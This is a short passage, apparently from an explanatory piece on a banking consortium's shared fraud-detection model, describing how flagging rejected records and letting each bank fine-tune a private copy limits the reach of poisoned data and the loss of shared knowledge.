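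A consortium can reduce these drawbacks by telling a member which records it rejected, so that the member can check them on its own premises and explain them. It can also keep strict caps on the shared model and let each member fine-tune a private copy on its own records. The bank with unusual transfers would then have a detector that recognises them, and any poison it added at that stage would affect only that bank. The other banks would not benefit from what that bank knows about those transfers.
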